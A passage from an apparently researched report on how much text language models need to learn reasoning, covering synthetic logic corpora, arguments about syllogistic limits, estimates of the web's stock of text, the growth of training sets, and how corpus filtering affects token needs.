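Ordinary writing contains few examples as clean as these. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) points out that online debates are full of fallacies, and that a model could learn too narrow a rule even from sound arguments. For example, if every instance of "F, and if F then G, so G" were about the Earth, nothing in the text would show that the rule also holds for other subjects.

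Additional Logic Training gives an already trained model further practice on proofs written by a program. The program fills the placeholders F and G with arbitrary content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, so a proof may concern a "Foo star". It uses about 50 deduction rules and writes proofs of one to eight steps. It also adds up to 20 distracting facts, many of them designed to look like usable premises but lack something the proof needs. Earlier logic corpora had smaller vocabularies and fewer rules, and they improved models less.

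The largest model they trained, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, improved on many kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | up to 30 |
| Maths and coding | up to 10 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | up to 6 |
| BBH, a collection of hard BIG-bench tasks | 5 |
| Other tasks | up to 2 |

Most of these figures are the best results on any single benchmark, so typical gains were smaller. The model had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which supports Gwern's view that ordinary text teaches logic inefficiently. Because it could already reason somewhat, the gains don't show how many proofs a model would need starting from nothing. Morishita and colleagues also had to use a training method that prevents forgetting, because made-up facts seemed likely to displace real knowledge.

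In *FOL-Pretrain*, Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters from scratch on first-order logic, the formal language of "and", "not", "all" and "some". They built a corpus of 3.5 billion tokens and trained the model on it for 9.8 billion tokens. The model reached 70% accuracy in classifying new formulas as true or false after 1.1 billion tokens for the more complex formulas and 3.2 billion for the simplest.

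These figures are not useful data thresholds because the test was flawed. "True" was the correct answer 95.3% of the time, so a program that always answered "True" would have scored higher than the model, whose final scores ranged from 76% to 92%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and also found that some long formulas revealed their own answers.

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested the reverse skill, working out a rule from examples. A program describes trains, each travelling east or west, and the model has to find a rule that correctly sorts them by direction. An easy rule is that a train goes east if it has a long carriage. The 20 levels range from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five conditions. Another program checks each proposed rule against every train.

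| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| The same model after training on SLR | 96% | 56% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% |

The trained model practised on only about 18,000 problems (own calculation), none of which used a rule from the test. It still scored higher on the test than GPT-4o, a much more capable model in general. The practice helped more on some other exams than on others. Its score on high-school statistics rose from 42.6% to 59.7%, but its score on LogiQA, a test of logical reading, rose only from 30.1% to 31.0%.

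Accuracy fell steeply as the rules became more complex, but the harder levels also had more trains and properties to consider, so rule length was not the only cause. OpenAI had trained o3 to write long chains of thought, and it did far better than the models that answered more directly. Helff and colleagues tested no models released after 2025, and newer ones may have closed more of the gap.

### Can any amount of data be enough?

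All these models still make some mistakes. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue that more data can never eliminate them all. They base the argument on syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises about three terms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Each statement has one of four forms (all, some, none, or some are not). There are 256 types of syllogism, of which only 24 are valid.

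Dong and colleagues say that a network reasons at the symbolic level if it correctly identifies every valid syllogism and constructs a counterexample to every invalid one, even for inputs unlike any it trained on. They compare other networks with their own sphere networks, which don't learn from data. A sphere network represents each term as a sphere and looks for an arrangement in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. If it finds one, the syllogism is invalid. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), from the same group, a sphere network classified all 256 types of syllogism correctly, taking about a minute on average for a valid one.

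Their case against learning from data has two main premises, followed by a step from syllogisms to logic in general.

1. Training data cannot distinguish all 24 valid types. From "all A are B" and "all B are C", it follows both that all A are C and that some A are C (assuming there are any). A language model has to divide a total probability of one between "all" and "some", so it can't give full probability to both.
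2. Training a network to go straight from premises to conclusion sets it conflicting goals. To recognise an input, it should fill in missing parts, but to reason soundly, it must not add anything to the premises.
3. Other logical reasoning depends on syllogisms, so a system that can't master them can't master logic.

The first premise confuses how likely a word is to come next with how likely a statement is to be true. A model asked separately whether each of two conclusions follows can answer "yes" with near certainty both times. In the paper's experiment, GPT-5 was given questions of roughly this kind, one for each of the 256 types of syllogism, in four styles of wording. It answered correctly in 98% to 100% of cases.

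The model's explanations were worse than its decisions. When long strings of random letters replaced the terms, it got all 256 decisions right but gave a faulty explanation for 25 of them. Dong and colleagues count these as failures, which is reasonable if the aim is sound reasoning. They argue that training ends once accuracy reaches 100%, so the explanations cannot improve. But developers train language models to reduce the loss, which can keep falling after every answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the learning that mattered came after the model had fitted its training set. Developers can also train a model directly on explanations.

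The evidence for the second premise comes mainly from Euler Net, a network that reads syllogisms as pictures of overlapping circles. After training on 80,000 examples, it scored 99.8% on a standard test but only 56% on circles of random size and position. The researchers repeatedly found its mistakes and added similar pictures to its training set, which raised its accuracy to 97.8%. On another test built from dictionary categories, it scored 100% on 8 of the 24 valid types of syllogism and between 50% and 83.3% on the rest. It also sometimes treated half a circle as a whole one. When the researchers trained a network to reject one sort of faulty picture, they could always draw another that fell between the accepted and rejected ones.

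This shows that a finite training set cannot include every odd input and that a perfect test score does not prove a system will never fail, but it doesn't show that the system must fail. A network might learn a rule that also gives the right answer on inputs that weren't in its training data, as Ye and colleagues' model did on most of its longer problems. The abstract of Dong and colleagues' paper ends with the more cautious claim that more data and training time "cannot ensure" symbolic-level reasoning, which is much easier to defend than the "cannot reach" in the paper's title.

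*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) also studies neural networks on syllogisms. It calls generalisation a "critical challenge", which leaves open whether a network could generalise.

The argument matters most where a single error would have serious consequences, as in checking a safety proof. It is less relevant to Gwern's doubt about whether a model could learn to reason at all. People make mistakes with syllogisms too, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason.

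### From artificial tasks to web text

In several of these experiments, the make-up of the training set mattered more than its size. Models learned to chain facts more easily when the training set had more inferences per fact, and they needed more kinds of task to solve new regression problems. The same may be true of web text, where thousands of pages can repeat one textbook example. If so, the k/p estimate, which divides the number of occasions needed to learn a skill by how often the skill comes up, should count only occasions that differ from each other.

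That makes the answer depend heavily on what counts as an occasion. Suppose a skill comes up once every 100 million tokens and a model needs 33,000 different examples, about the number of tasks at Raventós and colleagues' threshold. If every occasion in the text were different, 3.3 trillion tokens would be enough. But in their standard run the model trained on 128 million sequences drawn from those tasks, and that many occasions would take more than 10,000 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). Raventós and colleagues suggest that their finding may carry over to language, but say it is unclear how to sort a web corpus into tasks and measure its variety.

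Artificial training sets also lack the web's noise. Huang and colleagues' models did worse as the gaps between useful examples grew, so counts from clean data are probably too low for the web in this respect. But the counts could be too high in another respect, because most of the small models had to learn the language of their task from scratch, while a large model is already fluent by the time it is trained on most of its examples of logic.

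Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model trained on the web will reason better about some facts than others. Writers mention a famous person's birthplace in many contexts, which gives a model practice in combining it with other facts. They may mention an obscure person's birthplace only once. A model could memorise that fact and still be unable to use it as the second step of an inference unless it wrote out the first step.

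## How much text is there, and how much has been used?

Researchers estimate how much text is on the web by sampling, because nobody can count it all. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for Epoch AI how much public text people have written and when language models will have used all of it. The first version of the paper, published in 2022, had much lower figures.

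### Counting the pages

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

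The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the number of tokens is

$$250 \times 10^9 \times \frac{7000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 440 trillion. Since all three inputs are uncertain, the researchers also ran a simulation that drew each of them many times from a plausible range. Its median was 510 trillion tokens. It is probably higher than the simple product because their range for bytes per token, from 2 to 5, leaves more room below 4 than above it.

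| Stock | Tokens, median | 95% interval | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion | 0.5 petabytes |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion | 2 petabytes |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion | 12 petabytes |

The last column is this report's own calculation, assuming 4 bytes per token. The estimate for the whole web includes sites that search engines can't reach, such as most of Facebook, and is based on the number of internet users, not pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, assumed that each user had written about as much in each earlier year, and added up the years.

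The number of pages is the least certain of the inputs. For the same words, Google's ordinary search page shows only about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used. The index also seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep publishing. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or Google may limit the size of its index to save money. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock of text grows between 0% and 10% a year.

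Gwern's "countless petabytes" would be more text than exists. The indexed web holds about two petabytes of text, and the whole web holds about a dozen. The 10^16 tokens estimated earlier for learning a very rare skill obscured by noise are more than three times the whole web. But ZGCM-1 could already solve many school word problems after 4.19 trillion tokens, which is about 17 terabytes, or less than 1% of the indexed web (own arithmetic).

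### How much of it is worth using?

Much of the web is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use after removing duplicates, based on experiments in which developers filtered web text and compared the resulting models. That leaves between 51 and 204 trillion tokens of the indexed web. A model can also gain from training on the same text more than once, though less each time, so the researchers multiplied the stock by up to 5. Multiplying by 5 gives 255 to 1,020 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). Their published estimate of the effective stock, which includes both adjustments, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

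For rare skills, the token count before repetition may be more useful, since reading a worked proof five times doesn't provide five different proofs. If a model needs 100,000 different examples to learn a skill, 51 to 204 trillion tokens would be enough for skills that appear as rarely as once every 0.5 to 2 billion tokens (own arithmetic, ignoring noise and assuming no two examples are alike).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, puts the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10^13 tokens and adds that models already train on datasets approaching that limit. It cites Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 paper, which estimates an effective stock thirty times larger.

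The figure probably comes from their 2022 version, which put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. They assumed then that good text was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than curated collections. Because there are far more web pages than books, this finding raised their estimate fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

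Ten trillion tokens is too low an estimate of usable text. Filtering Common Crawl alone would leave 13 to 52 trillion (own arithmetic), and Llama 3 had already used more than 10 trillion. The figure might still be about right for text as careful as a textbook or a journal article. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) overestimates the stock of high-quality text at 4 × 10^14 tokens. That number appears to be Villalobos and colleagues' effective stock, which includes repetition.

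### When would one model use all of it?

To forecast demand for text, Villalobos and colleagues made two projections and gave them equal weight. One continued the past trend, in which the training sets of notable language models grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. The other was based on projected training compute and how much text it would require.

At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND. By Hoffmann and colleagues' results, training is compute-optimal at about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes N equal to D/20. Substituting this into the first formula and solving for D gives

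$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run with 5 × 10^28 FLOP of compute (C) would need a dataset (D) of about 408 trillion tokens, close to the effective stock. The model would have about 20 trillion parameters (own arithmetic). Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach this amount of compute in 2028. That is also their median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

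The simpler projection gives much the same date. If the largest training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and grew 2.4 times a year, they would have 58 to 86 trillion in 2026 and 330 to 500 trillion in 2028 (own arithmetic). Growth is so fast that large errors in the estimated stock of text change the date little. A stock ten times larger than estimated would delay it by less than three years.

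Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, reaches a similar date with a simpler calculation. The indexed web has about 30 times as much text as the largest training sets known at the time. Using all of it would require a model 30 times larger, and therefore 900 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, that takes about five years. The calculation leaves out filtering and repetition, which roughly cancel out.

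Developers could reach the limit sooner by overtraining, or training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 raises the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to 100. For the same compute, it requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which would bring the date forward to 2027. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers who overtrained by a factor of 100 would use the whole stock by 2025, but no developer is known to have used it all.

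Even then, developers could keep improving models by making them larger, with the stock of text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the gain could equal that from up to a hundredfold increase in compute under ordinary scaling, but that achieving it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Progress would slow over three to six years and then stop, unless developers found another source of improvement.

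The forecast is about how much text developers will want, which is different from how much a model needs to learn to reason. If models learn to reason from a few trillion tokens, using up the stock of text in 2028 would limit how much better they get, but they would have learned to reason years earlier.

### Have training sets grown as forecast?

Epoch AI keeps a database of training sets. These are some of the larger ones, in the order in which developers released the models.

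| Model | Developer | Date | Size of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.37 trillion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
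| Qwen3 (235B) | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

Qwen3 came out a year after Llama 3 and was trained on 2.4 times as much text, which matches the annual growth Villalobos and colleagues had projected. However, two models are too few to test the projection well. Several developers released strong models later in 2025 with only 14 to 23 trillion tokens, so the largest training set grew while typical ones grew little. The database's entries end in August 2025, too early to check whether anyone reached the 58 to 86 trillion tokens projected for 2026. Newer models, such as ZGCM-1, don't necessarily use more text.

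Other estimates of the growth rate fit less well. Epoch's database page gives 3.7 times a year for language models. At that rate, the largest training set would have held about 55 trillion tokens by April 2025, 50% more than Qwen3's. The previous edition of the safety review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gives a tenfold increase every three years, or about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the largest set would have held 32 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

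Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch's figures, defines the size of a training dataset as its number of unique data points. If training makes three passes through a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, the model processes 15 trillion tokens, but only 5 trillion are unique. Developers often announce a single total, and it may not be clear which of the two they mean. The difference matters here because repeating text doesn't use up any more of the available stock.

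A training set can also contain more tokens than a model trains on. Epoch lists GPT-3's training set at 370 billion, while the model trained on 300 billion tokens. Epoch's figure may count words, since Our World in Data gives words as the unit for language. Epoch also seems to have counted words for Databricks's model DBRX, which it lists at 9 trillion although the model reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens. If the GPT-3 figure is in words, its training set had about 490 billion tokens (own arithmetic, at three quarters of a word per token), and training ended before the model had used them all.

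Developers did not disclose some of these figures. Epoch lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That would be half the effective stock, but the figure looks like an estimate calculated from the model's training compute, so it is weak evidence that anyone has trained on that much text. Meta's Llama 4 was trained on images as well as text, so its 30 trillion tokens overstate the amount of writing.

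The largest models may have used more than any of these, but OpenAI and Google did not say how much text they used for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from training compute, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that models of that size used about 13 trillion tokens. If the largest training runs now take about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, as the growth rates quoted earlier suggest, the same formula gives 48 trillion tokens, or about a sixth of the effective stock (own arithmetic).

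### Do sparse models need more text?

The formula was designed for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters on each token. Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion of them for any one token. Training compute depends on the smaller number, so the same compute can train a sparse model on far more tokens than a dense model of the same total size. With Qwen3's compute of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a compute-optimal dense model would train on about 4 trillion tokens, a ninth of the number Qwen3 used.

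How much text a sparse model ought to have depends on which parameters one counts. Suppose that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applied to all of them, including those a given token doesn't use, and that the model has s times as many parameters in total as it uses per token. The demand formula would become

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,s}{6}\,C}$$

For Qwen3, s is about 10.7, so a model of its design would need 3.3 times as much text as a dense model trained with the same compute. It would use the entire effective stock of 300 trillion tokens in a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, while a dense model would need 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to use that much text. If compute grows fourfold each year from 7 × 10^26 FLOP, developers would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in about a year (own arithmetic).

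That is only an illustration, because the rule may not carry over in this form. Kimi K2 is also sparse, but Moonshot trained it on less than half as many tokens as Qwen3. Still, a forecast based on dense models could easily put the date a year or more too late. Sparse design increases demand for text, but this does not show that reasoning itself takes more text, because a developer may add parameters mainly so the model can store more facts.

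### Are developers already short of text?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a December 2024 talk that the field had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. According to TRT World, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that AI training had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that developers would have to turn to machine-written text.

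Both men have had access to unpublished company information, so their statements deserve some weight. But the largest training set that any developer had disclosed before Sutskever's talk had 18 trillion tokens, or 3.5% of the indexed web (own arithmetic). Musk's claim can't be true of all public text unless undisclosed training sets were many times larger. It is more plausible if he meant the most informative sources, such as textbooks and scientific papers, which developers use first. Andrew Duncan of Britain's Alan Turing Institute linked Musk's statement to a paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. In Villalobos and colleagues' forecast, 2026 is the early end of the range, not the most likely date.

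Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. This is sometimes taken as another sign that good text is running short, but cost could also explain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, and suggests that further scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic return. OpenAI had also found that reinforcement learning after pretraining was a good use of compute. The fact that GPT-4.5 kept to the trend is some evidence that a shortage of text was not yet holding back models of its size.

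Website owners have begun to restrict access to their text. In December 2024, Nicola Jones described in Nature an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that examines AI training data. The group looked at the best and most heavily used web sources in three large training sets. In 2023, site owners had blocked crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, from less than 3% of the tokens in those sources. A year later, the share was between 20% and 33%. Shayne Longpre, who leads the group, told Nature he strongly suspected the shortage was already starting to affect developers.

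The restrictions show that owners object to giving their text away, not that too little text exists. They also matter less for the total supply than the percentages suggest. Even if owners withdrew a third of the effective stock, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit only about six months earlier (own arithmetic). The effect on quality could be greater. Epoch AI expects copyright to restrict books and reputable news more than other text, and careful explanations may be more common in those sources than on the average web page. If so, losing a small share of tokens could remove a larger share of the examples of reasoning.

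Companies have also started to pay for text. OpenAI has signed agreements with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and with publishers including *The Atlantic* and *Time*. Developers may sign such agreements because they are running out of free text or because they want to avoid lawsuits. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other newspapers followed in April 2024. Spending might be a better indicator of whether text is running short. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues observed that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and they expected this to reverse if text became the bottleneck. Villalobos told *Nature* that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

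Chinese text is probably the clearest case of a real shortage. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that 1.3% of web content is in Chinese and nearly half is in English. If the same share holds for the indexed web, it contains about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which 0.7 to 2.7 trillion would survive filtering (own arithmetic). Llama 3's training set was more than five times the upper filtered estimate. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training sets by 2028.

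However, much of the problem is access. The messaging service WeChat and the video app Douyin hold a great deal of Chinese writing but don't share it with outside developers. The 1.3% figure may also be too low, since estimates of each language's share of the web vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures for English from 20% to 59%. The government's plan covers fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare, so it is partly meant to collect specialist data that the web never contained in any language.

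A lack of Chinese text doesn't necessarily prevent a Chinese company from training a model to reason. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, the largest disclosed training set in Epoch's database. That is several times the estimated amount of Chinese text on the indexed web, so most of it must come from other languages or from sources other than public web pages. The rules of arithmetic are the same in English and Chinese, but Chinese law and local history are much harder to learn from foreign text, so a shortage would affect a model's knowledge of those subjects first.

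### Private messages, books and speech

The largest unused supply of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold a similar amount. For messages, they multiplied the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 by an average length of 5.66 words, which they converted to 4.5 tokens. They seem to have multiplied by 0.8 where they should have divided. The correct figure would be about 7 tokens per message, or about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion (own arithmetic). The error matters little because they describe such estimates as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

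Adding private text to a high estimate of the indexed web would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the limit by only an estimated year and a half. Developers are unlikely to get even that much, because using private messages would seriously violate privacy and the text is divided among competing companies. Private text may also be poor material for learning to reason, since friends arranging to meet, for example, have little need to spell out an argument.

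The amount of unique text in email is harder to estimate. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, but most are newsletters and advertisements sent to many addresses. If a tenth were unique and had 50 words each, they would add about 625 trillion tokens a year. Work emails probably contain more explanation than chat messages, but companies have strong reasons to keep them private.

Books and scientific papers are a much smaller source of text, though probably a richer one. Villalobos and colleagues' 2022 estimate of 10 trillion tokens assumed about equal parts of web text and curated text, which would put all curated text at around 5 trillion tokens (own arithmetic), less than 2% of the effective stock. Many papers, reports and scanned books exist as PDF files, and developers must extract the text before they can use it. Villalobos and colleagues did not estimate these files separately,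 so their count of web pages may miss part of this supply. For learning to reason, a few trillion tokens of proofs, legal judgments and technical manuals could be more useful than a far larger number of tokens from social media posts.

Transcribing recorded speech would add relatively little text. Epoch AI estimates that the internet has around 10 trillion seconds of video. Even if all of it contained continuous speech at 160 words a minute, a complete transcript would come to about 33 trillion tokens, equal to 6.5% of the indexed web (own arithmetic). Lectures and tutorials, in which a speaker explains each step aloud, would be only a small part of that. The images could provide hundreds of trillions of tokens or more, but nobody has established how much they would help a model to follow an argument.

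Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Doubling the web's text this way makes no sense, but smaller projects are affordable, since about 115 people typing at that rate could write a billion tokens in a year (own arithmetic). Experts working through difficult problems would write much more slowly, but they could include the intermediate steps that published writing usually leaves out. A model might therefore learn more about reasoning from one of their pages than from many web pages.

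## Does cleaning the corpus reduce the text needed?

Most web pages give a model little practice in reasoning. If gradient noise from these pages obscures the training signal for a rare skill, removing them should reduce the number of tokens a model needs to learn it. But no filter recognises every useful passage, so cleaning also removes some of the text that teaches the skill.

### What a filter could gain

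Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the text, and a skill is five times as frequent in what remains. Each token then carries five times the signal, but only half the occasions to learn the skill remain (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). The table applies the two earlier estimates to a skill that helps on one token in 100 million (p = 10^-8, own arithmetic).

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed if 100,000 occasions suffice (k/p) | 10^13 | 2 × 10^12 |
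| Raw text needed to supply them | 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Training tokens needed to overcome noise (1/p²) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Raw text needed to supply them | 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 |

Both estimates say that the filter saves training, but they disagree about how much text has to exist. If the filter keeps a share r of the text and multiplies the skill's frequency by m, the raw text needed changes by these factors:

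$$\text{counting occasions: } \frac{1}{mr} \qquad\qquad \text{overcoming noise: } \frac{1}{m^2 r}$$

A filter can't create occasions, so mr is never more than 1, and the first factor never falls below 1. The second falls below 1 when m exceeds 1/√r, which is about 3.2 for a filter that keeps 10%. This difference gives a way to test the noise explanation. If noise is the obstacle, text from a good filter should train better models than unfiltered text, however much compute a developer has. Unfiltered text should overtake filtered text once the model is large enough and has trained for long enough if the number of occasions matters more.

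### How developers filter the web

Cleaning starts by extracting the text from a page's code and leaving out menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text, but Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that better extraction software raised a model's average score on 22 tests from 20.7 to at least 24.1, where 0 matches random guessing and 100 is perfect. Simple rules then remove pages in other languages, adult sites and pages that repeat themselves. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, took 96 snapshots of the web through this step and had about 36 trillion tokens left.

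The next step, deduplication, removes pages that are nearly the same as others. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, and a few more rules cut this to the 15 trillion of FineWeb. They had first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, but that left only 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the model. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages presumably stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so text found only in an old snapshot is often junk.

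A quality classifier then scores each remaining page. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a model that needs much less compute to predict the grades. They kept pages that scored at least 3, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb. Li and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to recognise text that resembles answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10% of pages by this score had an average score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the classifier was trained to look for text like Wikipedia's. Their whole process reduced 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 3.8 trillion, about 1.6% (own arithmetic).

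Developers may also mix other sources into the web text. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange answers, models trained on poorly filtered web text improved by up to 2.2 points, but the model trained on their own filtered text got 1.2 points worse.

Different classifiers rate different pages as high-quality. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) listed the 1,000 websites that supplied the most high-quality pages according to each of two classifiers, and only 368 sites were on both lists. The choice of classifier affects what a model learns. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with training on the same amount of Li and colleagues' corpus. FineWeb-Edu led to higher scores on school and university exam questions, while the other corpus led to higher scores on two tests of common sense.

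### How many tokens does filtering save?

The largest savings are on tests of knowledge. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, so it needed about a ninth as much text to match the FineWeb model (own arithmetic). Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so neither model was far above chance.

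The advantage persists in larger models. Li and colleagues' best model scored 63.7% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 66.2% after training on nearly six times as many. However, Li and colleagues say their models were weaker at code and maths, which they had not designed the filter to improve.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) includes a better-controlled comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. One model's corpus had gone through only the extraction and simple rules, and the other's contained the 10% of that text that Li and colleagues' classifier scored highest.

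| Test | No classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.6% | 63.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 47.7% | 50.7% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 43.4% |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The classifier helped with exam questions but made almost no difference on common-sense ones. The same work introduced BETR, a filter that picks the web pages most similar to practice questions from the tests. BETR matched the unfiltered result with 10.4 times less compute on ARC's easier questions, 5.2 times less on MMLU and 1.8 times less on WinoGrande, and averaged 4.7 times less across ten tests. If training text grows as the square root of compute, BETR needed 3.2, 2.3, 1.3 and 2.2 times fewer tokens, respectively (own arithmetic). The researchers suggest that selection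 works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents.

None of these tests requires many steps of reasoning. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, came closer by measuring models' loss on the correct answers to maths problems. They took pages from just below the top tier of Amazon's own web corpus, which was already ranked by quality. Their best filter kept pages that assumed some education, required several steps of thought and contained information that doesn't go out of date, which made up 10.3% of the text. After up to 57 billion training tokens, the loss was 18% lower on Minerva-Math, 6% lower on GSM8K and 2% lower on MMLU than with the unfiltered pages. On poorer pages, the filter reduced the loss by 27% on Minerva-Math and 18% on GSM8K.

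Filtering can help with reasoning more than with knowledge if the filter selects for reasoning. Stricter filters generally gave a lower loss on maths, while broader ones did better on MMLU, which covers law, history and other subjects that a narrow filter tends to discard. Varshney and colleagues chose their best filter by its results on these same tests and two coding tests, so those results probably overstate its benefit slightly. They also did not report how many unfiltered tokens would give the same loss on maths, so the saving for reasoning can't be compared with the ninefold saving on MMLU.

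It is also unclear whether the gain came from more frequent reasoning. Varshney and colleagues point out that 32% of the timeless text required at least intermediate reasoning, compared with 6% of the most short-lived news. But timeless pages made up 33% of the whole tier and about 31% of the pages that passed the other two requirements (own arithmetic), so by these labels timeless text was no richer in reasoning than the average page. Requiring timelessness still improved the maths results considerably. Perhaps a textbook explanation gives better practice for maths than an equally careful analysis of a recent election.

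Newer filters have brought smaller improvements over text that was already well filtered. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), an AI system designed the cleaning steps. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text scored 1.71 points higher across 18 tests than one trained on Li and colleagues' corpus. The gains were clearest on knowledge.

### Selecting tokens and writing like a textbook

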